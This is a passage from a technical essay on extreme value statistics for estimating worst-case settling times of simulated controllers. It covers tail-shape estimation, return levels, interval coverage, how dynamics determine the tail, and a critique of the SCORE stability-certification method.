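With 50 exceedances, a shape estimate of zero is compatible with either a clearly bounded tail or a clearly heavy one. With 500, the shape must be fairly close to zero, but its sign is still unknown. We need about 740 exceedances for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true shape of −0.1 from zero with the usual 5% test. If 5% of runs exceed the threshold, that requires nearly 15,000 runs.

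The endpoint is even less certain, because calculating it means dividing by the shape. If 500 exceedances give a shape estimate of −0.1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to −0.02. With the scale fixed, the endpoint could lie anywhere from less than 6 to almost 50 times the scale above the threshold. These calculations also assume a large sample. Belzile and Davison warn that in small samples the estimates can be heavily biased and may be far from normally distributed.

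### Where maximum likelihood breaks down

The variance formula holds only for shapes above −1/2. The difficulty comes from bounded tails, whose endpoint depends on the parameters. A small change in the shape can move the endpoint below the slowest run, which is then impossible under the model, so the likelihood falls to zero.

How much this matters depends on how many runs fall near the endpoint. At a shape of −1/2, the GPD's density falls in a straight line to zero at the endpoint. At −1 the distribution is uniform, with as many runs near the endpoint as anywhere else, and below −1 the density rises to infinity there. The theory accordingly has three cases, which *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) summarises from work by Richard Smith in 1985:

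- Above −1/2, maximum likelihood has its usual large-sample properties.
- Between −1 and −1/2, it generally gives an estimate, but the usual standard errors and confidence intervals do not apply.
- Below −1, it is unlikely to give an estimate at all.

*On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (Bücher and Segers, 2016) argues that Smith's proof for the first case has a gap and gives a new proof for the GEV distribution.

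The fit can fail even when the true shape is well above −1/2. For shapes below −1, the likelihood grows without limit as the endpoint moves down towards the slowest observed run. Drees and colleagues therefore search only among shapes above −1/2. Software does not always report an error when the true shape is below −1/2, so an estimate near or below that value is a warning in itself. One of the fits by Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan, to the training times of 506 Gaussian-process models, has a shape of −0.72. If the true shape is close to that, the usual formula for the estimate's standard error is invalid.

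Probability-weighted moments avoid this particular problem. For the GPD, the method needs only two averages. Let A be the mean excess, and let B be the mean of the smaller of two excesses picked at random. Then:

ξ = 2 − A/(A − B) and σᵤ = AB/(A − B)

B is half of A for an exponential tail, which gives a shape of zero, and two thirds of A for a uniform distribution, which gives a shape of −1. The calculation involves no iterative search, so it cannot fail to converge, and it works well in small samples. In large samples its estimates are approximately normal for any shape below 1/2, including shapes below −1/2, where the standard theory for maximum likelihood does not hold.

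Its estimate of the shape is no more certain, though. If A is 0.100 seconds, a B of 0.052 seconds gives a shape of −0.08 and a B of 0.048 seconds gives +0.08, so a difference of four thousandths of a second in one average changes a bounded tail into a heavy one. The formulas can also put the fitted endpoint below the slowest observed run, so the analyst has to check for this separately. For settling times, it makes sense to compute both estimates and investigate if they disagree. For the Padua rainfall, they were nearly identical.

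### Checking the fit

A quantile plot compares the sorted excesses with the values the fitted distribution predicts for them. If there are k excesses, the plot pairs the j-th smallest with the j/(k + 1) quantile of the fitted distribution. If the model fits well, the points lie close to the diagonal.

The points at the top matter most for extrapolation, but they also vary most. With an exponential tail, the middle 95% of values for the largest excess spans about five times the scale. For the pendulum, with a scale of about 0.1 seconds, that is about half a second, as much as the distance from the threshold at 2.9 seconds to the slowest run at 3.4. The highest point can therefore lie well off the diagonal when the model is right, or close to it when the model is wrong. The analyst can simulate many samples from the fitted distribution, refit each one, and draw a band that shows how far the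 points stray when the model is right.

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan use quantile plots to decide how far they can extrapolate, and judge that the pendulum fit might be valid up to 3.3 seconds. But the slowest run had taken 3.4 seconds, so this limit is within the range they had already observed. A quantile plot has no points beyond the slowest run, so it cannot show how far past that run the model holds.

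The Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises goodness-of-fit tests each summarize the gap between the observed and fitted distributions in a single number. Anderson–Darling gives more weight to the tails, and it was better at detecting a poor fit in simulations that Belzile and Davison review. The published tables for these tests assume unrounded data, so settling times recorded in steps of 0.02 seconds need interpolation or an adjusted test.

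Using such tests to choose a threshold brings back the problem of searching. An analyst who tests 20 thresholds at the 5% level can expect one false rejection if the model is right at all of them. Standard corrections for repeated testing assume independent tests, but these tests share most of their data. Raising the threshold also leaves fewer exceedances, so a test may stop rejecting the model only because there is too little data to detect a poor fit.

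A distribution can also pass a goodness-of-fit test and still be far off further into the tail. For example, the probabilities given by an exponential tail and a bounded tail with a shape of −0.1 and the same mean excess never differ by more than 2.2 percentage points. In a sample of 500 exceedances, the largest gap between the observed and true distributions is typically about 4 points, so a test would usually accept both. But if the threshold is 2.9 seconds, 5% of runs exceed it, and the mean excess is 0.1 seconds, the time that one run in ten million exceeds is 4.2 seconds with the exponential tail and 3.7 seconds with the bounded one.

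## Return levels, confidence intervals and the chance of a slower run

The m-run return level is the settling time that one run in m exceeds on average. The time that one run in ten million exceeds is therefore the ten-million-run return level. Engineers usually summarise a fitted tail with a few return levels, since a time in seconds is easier to use than scale and shape parameters.

### From the fitted tail to a return level

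Let ζ be the probability that a run exceeds the threshold u. Under the threshold model, the probability that a run takes longer than some time z above u is:

P(X > z) = ζ [1 + ξ(z − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for z gives the m-run return level:

zₘ = u + (σᵤ/ξ)[(mζ)^ξ − 1]

If the shape is zero, the probability is ζ exp(−(z − u)/σᵤ), and the return level becomes:

zₘ = u + σᵤ ln(mζ)

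The expected number of exceedances in m runs is mζ. It must be above 1, because otherwise the return level would lie below the threshold, where the model does not apply.

When the shape is zero, each doubling of m adds σᵤ ln 2 to the return level, or about 0.69 times the scale. When the shape is −0.1, each doubling adds about 7% less than the one before, and when it is +0.1, about 7% more.

The ball-and-beam results of Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan agree with this formula. Their fitted scale is 0.5 seconds and their shape is 0.0, so each doubling of the number of runs should add 0.35 seconds. They report return levels of 17.4, 17.8, 18.3 and 18.6 seconds for 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 runs. The increases of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 seconds match the formula's 0.35, 0.46 and 0.35 to within rounding. This check doesn't depend on the printed threshold, which is probably wrong.

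The TORA results fail the same check. With a scale of 1.5 seconds and a shape of zero, the return level should rise by 3.5 seconds between 1,000 and 10,000 runs. The reported levels rise by only 2.3 seconds, from 111.6 to 113.9. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since even a shape of −0.05 would give a rise of about 3 seconds. At least one of the printed numbers must be wrong or come from a different fit.

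### Why a return level is not an upper bound

A single run stays below the m-run return level with probability 1 − 1/m, and all of m independent runs stay below it with probability (1 − 1/m)^m. When m is large, this second probability is close to 1/e, or 37%, so the slowest of the m runs has about a 63% chance of exceeding the level. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, also give the chances of different numbers of exceedances: 37% for none, 37% for exactly one, 18% for two and 6% for three.

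The return level is thus roughly the 37% quantile of the maximum, below its median. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan describe it as the expected worst case in the next m runs, but the expected value of the maximum is higher. When the shape parameter is zero, the median time of the slowest of m runs exceeds the return level by 0.37 times the scale parameter, and the mean exceeds it by 0.58 times. For 10,000 ball-and-beam runs, the return level is 18.6 seconds, the median 18.8 and the mean 18.9.

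The difference is small here only because the tail is light. Logistic regression training has a heavier tail, with a fitted shape parameter of 0.9, and its reported 10,000-run level is 20.4 seconds. Under that fit, the slowest of 10,000 runs would average on the order of 100 seconds.

Someone who wants a time that the next m runs will probably all stay below needs a prediction bound. For a 95% bound, we look for the return period M that satisfies:

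(1 − 1/M)^m = 0.95

The solution is M = 1/(1 − 0.95^(1/m)), which is very close to m/(−ln 0.95), or 19.5m. The 95% prediction bound for the next m runs is therefore the 19.5m-run return level. When the shape is zero, this bound exceeds the m-run level by σᵤ ln 19.5, or 2.97 times the scale. For the next 10,000 ball-and-beam runs, the bound is 18.6 + 1.5 = 20.1 seconds. The 99% bound uses a return period of 99.5m and is 20.9 seconds. For the logistic regression fit, the 95% bound is about 160 seconds, eight times the return level.

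Even if there are only as many future runs as past ones, the return period is 19.5 times the sample size, so this calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. The 20.1-second figure also assumes that the fitted parameters are exactly right.

### Three ways to compute a confidence interval

The delta method treats the return level as a linear function of the parameters near their estimates. If d is the vector of derivatives of the return level with respect to the parameters, and V is the covariance matrix of the estimates, the variance of the estimated level is approximately dᵀVd. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it is always symmetric.

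For a shape estimate of zero, the calculation gives a fairly simple formula. Let L be ln(mζ) and k the number of exceedances. The standard error is then approximately:

σᵤ √{[1 + L² + L²(1 − L/2)²]/k}

The term L²(1 − L/2)² appears only because the shape is unknown. For distant levels it is larger than the other terms, so the standard error grows roughly as L², while the level grows only as L.

The intervals that Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan report look like delta-method intervals. For the ball and beam, their interval for the 10,000-run return level is 17.9 to 19.3 seconds, a margin of 0.7 seconds either side. The delta-method formula gives the same margin with 230 exceedances, about as many as would exceed their starting threshold if settling times were normally distributed.

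Symmetric intervals for different return levels can be inconsistent with each other. For logistic regression, the same paper gives an interval from 11.9 to 19.9 seconds for the 5,000-run level and from 10.6 to 30.2 seconds for the 10,000-run level. The lower limit falls by 1.3 seconds, to below the fitted threshold of 10.7 seconds, although the 10,000-run level cannot be below the 5,000-run level. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) mentions this problem and uses profile likelihood instead. With a shape of zero, the lower limit must eventually fall as the return period increases, whatever the sample size, because the margin grows faster than the level.

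This is because the data give much stronger evidence against return levels that are too low than against ones that are too high. If several observed runs took more than 18 seconds, a 10,000-run level of 16 seconds is hard to believe, but there is much less evidence against a level of 22 seconds.

Profile likelihood allows for this asymmetry. The analyst rewrites the model so that the return level is one of its parameters, then finds, for each candidate level, the values of the other parameters that make the data most likely. The interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum, where 1.92 is half the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

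Belzile and Davison applied this method to daily rainfall at an airport in Venezuela, where 142 days exceeded a threshold of 27 millimetres. They estimated the median of the largest daily total in 50 years at 148 millimetres, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247. The interval extends 39 millimetres below the estimate and 99 above it.

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by resampling rather than with a formula. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the observed excesses, with replacement, then refits the tail and recomputes the return level. After about a thousand repetitions, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the recomputed levels are the endpoints of the 95% confidence interval. A parametric bootstrap simulates the new samples from the fitted distribution instead.

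Resampling tends to shorten the tail. No resample can contain a run slower than the slowest observed one, and each has about a 37% chance of leaving that run out, by the same arithmetic as for return levels. Leaving it out matters because the slowest runs have the most influence on the estimated shape.

### How often the intervals contain the true level

A 95% interval should contain the true return level in 95% of repeated samples. Researchers can test this by simulating many samples from a known distribution. Delft Hydraulics' *Extreme wave statistics* (2007) reports such a test for the wave height exceeded once in 10,000 years, using 1,000 samples of each size from a GPD fitted to wave heights off the Dutch coast.

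| Method | Exceedances per sample | Intervals containing the true level | True level above the interval | Average width, relative to the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 50 | 87% | 13% | 3.1 |
| Delta | 250 | 97% | 3% | 1.2 |
| Profile likelihood | 50 | 87% | 6% | 13.8 |
| Profile likelihood | 250 | 91% | 4% | 0.9 |
| Bootstrap (1,000 resamples) | 50 | 80% | 20% | 4.6 |
| Bootstrap (1,000 resamples) | 250 | 89% | 11% | 0.75 |

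Ideally, the true level would be above the interval only 2.5% of the time. For settling times, an interval that is too low is the dangerous error, because slow runs are then more common than the analyst thinks. With 50 exceedances, the true level was above the bootstrap interval eight times as often as it should have been. Profile likelihood did better, but its intervals were on average almost 14 times as wide as the level they were estimating, so they were of little practical use.

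Belzile and Davison tested a case closer to a simulation study. They generated 1,800 values, kept the largest 20, 40 or 60, and predicted features of the maximum of 9,000 values, using shape parameters of −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The true value should have exceeded the upper limit of their symmetric intervals 5% of the time, but it did so about 30% of the time. Computing the intervals on a logarithmic scale reduced this only to 20–30%. They conclude that nobody should use such intervals for these quantities.

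Profile likelihood intervals usually had good overall coverage in tests, but the true value could still exceed the upper limit more than twice as often as intended. Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape parameter when there are 60 exceedances or fewer, which shifts the whole interval downwards. A more elaborate correction mostly fixed this with 60 exceedances, but made the intervals about 25% wider.

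*Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026) recommends bootstrap confidence intervals for moderate samples because the bootstrap does not assume normally distributed estimates. But *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* reports that these intervals have poor coverage, as Delft Hydraulics also found when fitting by maximum likelihood. When Delft Hydraulics used probability-weighted moments instead, the intervals contained the true return level 92–95% of the time, so the fitting method may matter more than the resampling.

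For controllers with several hundred exceedances, the choice of method matters less, at least for levels near the sample size. Profile likelihood is still a sensible default for more distant levels. If the simulator is fast, the analyst can also measure the spread of the return-level estimates directly by running new batches. For the pendulum, 20 batches of 10,000 runs would take about 52 minutes and give 20 independent estimates.

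### Extrapolating beyond the sample

The ball-and-beam figures also show how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose 500 of 10,000 runs exceed a threshold of 15.5 seconds and the fitted scale is 0.5 seconds. With a shape of zero, these values give the reported 10,000-run level of 18.6 seconds. The table shows return levels for three shape estimates, with 95% margins from the delta method.

| Return period (runs) | Shape −0.1 | Shape 0 | Shape +0.1 |
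|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.1 ± 0.2 s | 17.5 ± 0.2 s | 17.9 ± 0.4 s |
| 10,000 | 17.8 ± 0.4 s | 18.6 ± 0.6 s | 19.8 ± 1.1 s |
| 100,000 | 18.4 ± 0.6 s | 19.8 ± 1.3 s | 22.2 ± 2.6 s |
| 1,000,000 | 18.8 ± 0.9 s | 20.9 ± 2.1 s | 25.3 ± 5.2 s |

The three shapes give levels within 0.8 seconds of each other at 1,000 runs, but 6.5 seconds apart at a million. The margins also grow, fastest for the heavy tail. In reality, the intervals for the distant levels would be lopsided and extend further upwards than the table suggests.

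Assuming that the shape is exactly zero makes the intervals much narrower. In the middle column, it would reduce the margin for a million runs from 2.1 seconds to 0.5. Analysts of program timing make this assumption when they fit only the Gumbel distribution. The narrower interval is justified only if they have independent grounds for the assumption.

Outside information about the shape parameter can narrow the interval without fixing the parameter at a single value. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) combined the data with a prior distribution for the shape, centred on 0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.034, which the Environment Agency had based on estimates from individual sites. This narrowed the 95% interval for the 10,000-year sea level by 2.5 metres. An analyst could build a similar prior from shape estimates for earlier controllers of the same system,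 but it should be fairly wide because retraining can change settling times abruptly.

None of these intervals accounts for the bias from a threshold that is too low. Belzile and Davison calculate that for a normal distribution, the best shape parameter is −0.18 for the largest 3.3% of values but −0.06 for the maximum of 9,000 values. Extrapolating with −0.18 would therefore underestimate distant return levels. For a lognormal distribution, the shape parameter is 0.27 at the same threshold and 0.19 for the maximum, so extrapolating with 0.27 would overestimate them.

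### Predicting the slowest future run

A confidence interval for a return level estimates a fixed number, so it becomes very narrow with enough runs. A prediction bound for the slowest of the next 10,000 runs must also allow for the randomness of those runs, which remains however much the analyst knows about the distribution.

Suppose the fitted ball-and-beam parameters are exactly right, so that the 10,000-run level is 18.6 seconds. The slowest of the next 10,000 runs would still exceed the published interval's upper limit of 19.3 seconds about 22% of the time, and fall below its lower limit of 17.9 seconds about 2% of the time. If the published prediction were judged by whether the observed maximum fell inside this interval, a correct fit would therefore fail almost one time in four.

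The Venezuelan rainfall is a more serious example. In December 1999, just after the data in Belzile and Davison's first analysis ended, 410 millimetres fell in one day. The interval's upper limit was 247 millimetres, but the interval was for the median of 50-year maxima, and half of all such maxima exceed the median by definition.

A useful prediction bound has to include both the randomness of future runs and the uncertainty in the parameters. The standard approach is to average over many plausible sets of parameters:

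1. Draw many sets of values for ζ, σᵤ and ξ, either from a Bayesian posterior distribution or by refitting the tail to bootstrap samples.
2. For a candidate time z and each parameter set, calculate the probability that all m runs stay below z, which is F(z)^m.
3. Average these probabilities over the parameter sets.
4. Adjust z until the average is 0.95.

The averages for all values of z make up the predictive distribution of the maximum. An analyst who instead averages the probabilities for a single run first, and then uses the 19.5m rule, treats the future runs as independent even though they all share the same unknown parameters. This makes the bound higher than necessary.

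Averaging over the shape raises the 95% bound in the ball-and-beam example above from 20.1 to 20.4 seconds if the shape is −0.05, 0 or 0.05 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. This is slightly less uncertainty than 500 exceedances would leave. With the other parameters fixed, the chance that one of the next 10,000 runs exceeds 20.1 seconds is 0.2%, 5% or 23% for the three shapes respectively. The weighted average is about 8%, so 20.1 seconds is actually a 92% bound.

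For the next million runs, the effect is much larger. The bound that ignores parameter uncertainty is 22.4 seconds, but the chance of exceeding it is about 21%. Averaging over that uncertainty raises the bound to 24.0 seconds. The errors do not cancel, because underestimating the shape by 0.05 adds far more risk than overestimating it by 0.05 removes.

Simulation studies have found the same bias. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, repeatedly fitted a GEV distribution to 50 simulated annual maxima by maximum likelihood. New values exceeded the estimated 200-year level 2.24 times as often as they should have, so it was really an 89-year level, and the estimated 50-year level was a 36-year level. Bayesian prediction removed most of the bias and was almost perfectly calibrated with 100 maxima.

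In *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty with application to ocean storm*, Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015) found a similar result for the threshold method. They simulated 10,000 data sets of 500 values and predicted a future maximum from each. Predictions from a single set of fitted parameters were too narrow, so unusually large maxima occurred more often than predicted. Averaging the predictions over the posterior distribution of the parameters worked much better.

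The choice of prior still matters. Jewson and colleagues obtained their best results with a flat prior for the shape parameter, while Jeffreys' prior, a common default, did worse than maximum likelihood. A bootstrap version needs no prior, but if the resampled tails are too short, the prediction bound will probably be too low.

Hall, Peng and Tajvidi show in *Effect of extrapolation on coverage accuracy of prediction intervals* that predictions from Pareto-type data, which have heavy tails, can extend exponentially far into the future without serious errors in how often the prediction intervals are right. However, an interval can be right very often because it is very wide.

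With few exceedances, averaging can produce implausibly large predictions. Northrop and colleagues analysed 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico, measuring each by its significant wave height, a standard summary of how rough the sea is. Using the largest quarter of the storms, they predicted a median 10,000-year maximum of 56.7 metres, while the largest significant wave height ever measured was 20.63 metres. The prediction was so high mainly because the data could not rule out a very heavy tail.

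Wave heights must have some physical limit, so one remedy is to allow only negative values of the shape parameter. Northrop and colleagues warn that this can underestimate the size of rare events over the periods that matter in practice. They prefer a prior that rules out implausible values but otherwise lets the data determine the shape.

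## What the dynamics say about the tail, and whether a finite worst case can be estimated

Unlike wave heights, which must have some physical limit, settling times need not have a maximum. Whether they do depends on why the slowest runs are slow, and an analyst can often find the cause from the closed-loop equations. Three common causes lead to three different shape parameters. For each cause, published work describes how settling time behaves near the worst states. Deriving the tail of a controller's settling times from that behavior takes a short calculation, but no published study appears to have made or tested it.

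### One slowest case

Zanotta and colleagues derive the shape parameter for the rate of change of a Lyapunov function. Their argument also applies to settling times if the same assumptions hold.

Suppose one combination of starting state and disturbances gives the longest settling time, t\*, and that the settling time falls below t\* by an amount proportional to the p-th power of the distance from that combination. A smooth peak has p = 2. If the worst combination is in a corner of the allowed range and the settling time rises steadily toward that corner, p = 1.

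Runs within z seconds of t\* come from a small region around the worst combination, whose width is proportional to z^(1/p). If a run depends on d random numbers, the volume of this region is proportional to z^(d/p). The probability density is roughly constant across such a small region, so for some constant K:

P(settling time > t\* − z) ≈ K z^(d/p)

Under a GPD with a negative shape, the probability of landing within z of the endpoint is proportional to z^(−1/ξ). Matching the two powers gives:

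ξ = −p/d

The damped oscillator released from rest at a random position between 0 and 1 is the simplest example. The position is the only random number, and the settling time is longest at the edge of the range, so p = 1, d = 1 and the shape is −1. The settling times are spread evenly just below the maximum.

Each pendulum run has 302 random numbers, but normally only those drawn before it settles count, because the lemma excludes directions in which nothing changes. The slowest observed run took 3.4 seconds, which leaves about 34 disturbances and two starting values, so d is about 36. If all these numbers are at the ends of their ranges in the worst case, the shape is −1/36, or about −0.03. With a smooth peak, it is about −0.06. The slowest ball-and-beam run took 19.3 seconds and depended on almost 200 random numbers, which gives a shape of −0.005 for p = 1.

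More random numbers push the shape parameter towards zero, because a run comes close to the maximum only when all of them are unfavourable at once. With d = 36 and p = 1, halving the distance to the maximum makes runs within that distance 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) times rarer. The tail has an end, but it thins out so much before reaching it that it looks exponential over any range a sample can cover.

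The order p can also differ between directions. The width of the region is then z^(1/pᵢ) in direction i, and multiplying the widths gives −1/ξ = Σ 1/pᵢ. Extreme value theory for chaotic systems has a similar rule. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives an example in which the sum of the exponents from three groups of directions determines the tail, and *Extreme value laws in dynamical systems under physical observables* (2011) conjectures a general formula in which some dimensions are not whole numbers.

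The formula describes only the very end of the tail, which random runs may never reach. In a made-up example, each of 36 random numbers independently shortens a run by between 0 and 0.1 seconds, with all amounts equally likely. The longest possible settling time is then 1.8 seconds above the mean, but the slowest of 10,000 runs is typically only about 0.65 seconds above it, and the slowest of ten million about 0.9. The observed times roughly follow a bell curve, so a GPD fitted to the slowest 5% would have a shape of roughly −0.15 rather than the formula's −0.03. The fitted endpoint would be about 0.9 seconds above the mean, half the true distance.

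### Starting states near a basin boundary

Ray, Pal and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating long transient time in deterministic systems by resetting*, simulated two systems, each from five million starting states, and recorded how long each run took to reach a stable equilibrium. In the first system, an oscillator that spirals into a single equilibrium, the times had an upper limit. The second was the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos, with parameters that give it two stable equilibria. Its times followed an exponential distribution.

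The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states that lead to it. In the Lorenz system the two basins are intermingled, so many starting states lie close to a boundary between them, and the slow runs start near these boundaries.

For example, suppose a pendulum's controller can push only up to a certain strength. At some angle the strongest push balances gravity, so the pendulum can stand still there, but the slightest deviation makes it rise or fall. This unstable equilibrium is a saddle, which means that the system approaches it from some directions and leaves it in others. The starting states that lead exactly into the saddle form the boundary between recovering and falling.

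A run that starts a small distance δ from the boundary passes close to the saddle. While it is there, its distance from the boundary grows as δe^(λt), where λ is the growth rate of small deviations. It leaves when the distance reaches some fixed size κ, which takes:

T = (1/λ) ln(κ/δ)

*Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) derives this time for a linear system and notes that similar conclusions hold for nonlinear systems that pass close enough to the saddle. *From Transition-State Geometry to Gap Times* (2026) obtains the same logarithm, plus a correction that stays bounded as δ shrinks. It also notes that a run starting exactly on the boundary may never leave.

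The tail follows from the formula for T. If starting states are spread evenly across the boundary, the chance of starting within a distance δ of it is proportional to δ. A run takes longer than t only if it starts within κe^(−λt) of the boundary, so P(T > t) is proportional to e^(−λt). This is an exponential tail, with shape parameter zero and scale parameter 1/λ. Settling times therefore have no upper bound, and each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds about 2.3/λ seconds to the slowest.

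Small disturbances do not remove this tail. *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line* (2018) considers a system that starts exactly on the boundary and receives random noise of size ε. The system's distance from the boundary is εe^(λt) times a random factor, so it typically leaves after a time proportional to ln(1/ε). It stays much longer only if the random factor is close to zero, and the probability of this again falls roughly as e^(−λt).

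In chaotic systems the boundary can fill almost the whole space. *Chaotic saddles in a generalized Lorenz model of magnetoconvection* (2020) reports one with a dimension of 2.9994 in a three-dimensional space. The probability that a run has not yet escaped from the region around this boundary also decays exponentially over time. But Cantisán et al. (2020), in *Transient dynamics of the Lorenz system with a parameter drift*, found that some starting states took a long time only because their oscillations died down slowly, not because they were close to a boundary.

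The link between scale and growth rate lets the analyst check, without further runs, whether a saddle could have produced a fitted tail. In the pendulum model, a constant push u balances gravity at the angle whose tangent is u, and the growth rate there is (1 + u²)^(1/4). The fitted scale of 0.1 seconds would require a growth rate of λ = 10, and so a push of about 100, whereas a push of 1.6 holds the pendulum at 1 radian, the edge of the starting range. A saddle could have this growth rate only if the network's push changed very steeply with the angle, so the published pendulum tail probably has another cause.

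If runs on the far side of the boundary never settle, the sample should contain some runs that do not settle. But there could still be a boundary if every sampled run settles, because runs on both sides may settle, for example if the pendulum can swing round either way and the program treats a full turn as upright.

### Bottlenecks and random plant parameters

A closed loop can also slow down where it has no equilibrium but almost has one. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) lists this among several causes of long delays and calls the slow region a bottleneck or "ghost". The standard equation for it is:

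dx/dt = δ + x²

For positive δ, x always increases, but it slows to a speed of δ near x = 0. It takes a time of π/√δ to pass from far below zero to far above. *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (Kuehn, 2008) notes that this inverse square-root law holds for any generic bottleneck of this type, however many variables the system has. *Dynamics of viscoelastic snap-through* (2018) found the same law in simulations of a truss that snaps from one shape to another, but only in part of the range studied.

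In a controlled machine, δ could be the margin by which a motor overcomes gravity and friction at the hardest point of its path. If the margin is the same in every run, the delay is limited. Engineers often test a controller with randomly varied masses, friction or motor strength, however, and then the margin varies too. Suppose it is uniform between 0 and 1. The delay is longer than t when δ is below π²/t², so for long delays:

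P(T > t) = π²/t²

A GPD with a positive shape ξ has a tail proportional to t^(−1/ξ), so a tail proportional to t^(−2) has a shape of 1/2. About one run in 1,000 takes more than 100 seconds, and one in 100,000 takes more than 1,000 seconds. The settling time has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

The result depends on the lowest value δ can take. If δ never falls below 0.0001, the longest delay is 314 seconds, though the tail looks heavy almost up to that point. When δ is negative, the equation has two equilibria, at ±√(−δ), as *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (2023) describes. One is stable, so a run can get stuck there and never settle. Kuehn shows that the square-root law changes in special cases. With x⁴ in place of x², for example, the delay is proportional to δ^(−3/4), and the shape becomes 3/4.

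Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan kept the physical parameters fixed and drew a new disturbance every tenth of a second, so their pendulum had no random margin of this kind. A steady wind of random strength could create one.

| Cause of the slow runs | Settling time near the worst states | Shape | Longest settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slowest case | t\* minus a multiple of (distance)^p | −p/d | t\* |
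| Basin boundary | (1/λ) ln(1/distance) | 0 | None |
| Bottleneck with a random margin that can reach zero | Proportional to 1/√δ | 1/2 | None |

### What a fitted shape of 0.0 leaves open

Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan report a shape parameter of 0.0 for all three controllers, but they describe the tail as infinite for the pendulum and the ball and beam and finite for TORA. A shape that rounds to 0.0 is compatible with either a finite or an infinite tail. It could come from a basin boundary, where settling times have no maximum, or from a single slowest case that depends on dozens of random numbers.

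This uncertainty about the shape matters little for return levels but is decisive for the true worst case. In the earlier pendulum example with a scale of 0.1 seconds, changing the shape from zero to −1/36 lowers the settling time that one run in ten million exceeds from 4.2 to 4.0 seconds. With a shape of zero, settling times have no finite upper limit, while a shape of −1/36 puts the limit at 6.5 seconds.

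More runs help only up to a point. An analyst would need about 10,000 exceedances for an 80% chance of distinguishing a shape of −1/36 from zero. For the pendulum, this would require 200,000 runs and less than an hour of computing. The ball and beam has a shape of −0.005, which is closer to zero, so the same chance would require about six million runs and five days. Both estimates assume that the excesses follow a GPD exactly. In the example with 36 random delays, the error from that assumption was several times as large as the shape.

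The analyst can test this more directly in the simulator by taking one of the slowest runs, keeping its disturbances fixed, and searching nearby for starting states that are slower still. Near a basin boundary, the settling time rises by about 0.69/λ each time the distance to the boundary halves, whereas near a single slowest case it levels off. Double-precision numbers allow about 50 halvings, so even next to a boundary the computed time can rise by only about 35/λ. This test can show why the runs already found are slow, but not whether slower ones exist elsewhere.

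### Estimating an endpoint with SCORE

Any continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a finite maximum, so the Lyapunov derivative in SCORE has one. Settling time has no such guarantee, because it is discontinuous and can be infinite.

SCORE starts from a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V decreases along every path that starts where V is at most ρ, all those paths lead to the target. The analyst checks the small inner region where V is below ρ₀ by other means, and must still show that the largest value of V̇, the rate of change of V, is negative in the region between the two levels.

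1. Many independent searches start at random points in this region. At each step, a search moves uphill on V̇, adds random noise, and returns to the region if it has left it. It keeps only its final value of V̇.
2. The program divides these values into blocks and fits a GEV distribution to the block maxima. It stops with a failure if the fitted shape is zero or positive.
3. It calculates the endpoint and a bootstrap upper confidence bound for it.
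4. It accepts the level ρ if this bound is below zero and a goodness-of-fit test does not reject the GEV distribution.

The program then repeats the procedure with other values of ρ to find the largest acceptable one. Unacceptable values often fail quickly, because a single point with positive V̇ is enough to reject them.

Zanotta and colleagues tested SCORE on the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system whose true region of attraction is known. Sum-of-squares programming, an exact method that proves inequalities between polynomials, certified 95% of the region's area. SCORE certified 83% using the same Lyapunov function and a nominal confidence of 99%. Its region lies inside the one the exact method proved, so the certificate was correct in this case. With the team's own, simpler Lyapunov function, SCORE certified only 37%.

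The second test used linear systems with up to 500 variables and a ten-minute limit. SCORE accepted the 500-variable system at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, while sum-of-squares programming handled at most 20 variables. This shows the procedure is fast, but a linear system is an easy case. Its stability depends only on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which a computer can find in about a second, and Zanotta and colleagues had built the matrix to be stable. They did not report comparing the estimated maximum of V̇ with the true one.

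Such a comparison would be useful because the shape −p/d causes problems in both low and high dimensions. For a smooth peak in two dimensions it is −1, where maximum likelihood loses its usual properties. In 500 dimensions it is −0.004, which is so close to zero that estimates scattered around it would be positive, and the fit would fail, almost half the time. Fits probably pass more often while the samples are still far from the peak and roughly follow a bell curve, but then the estimated endpoint may be too low.

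The searches reduce this problem by concentrating near the peak. The strength of their noise depends on a setting called the temperature, T. Around a smooth peak in N dimensions, the final values should lie about NT/2 below the maximum, with a standard deviation of T√(N/2). The maximum is therefore about 16 standard deviations above the average sample in 500 dimensions, but only one standard deviation above it in two dimensions. A low enough temperature makes the gap negligible in absolute terms. However, a search at low temperature rarely moves from one peak to another, so it may never reach the highest one.

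The guarantee holds in full only if the searches have reached their long-run distribution. If the actual distribution differs from it by at most some amount in total probability, every stated probability weakens by at most that amount. Zanotta and colleagues give no way to use a finite run to bound this difference, and note that passing the goodness-of-fit test does not prove adequate coverage.

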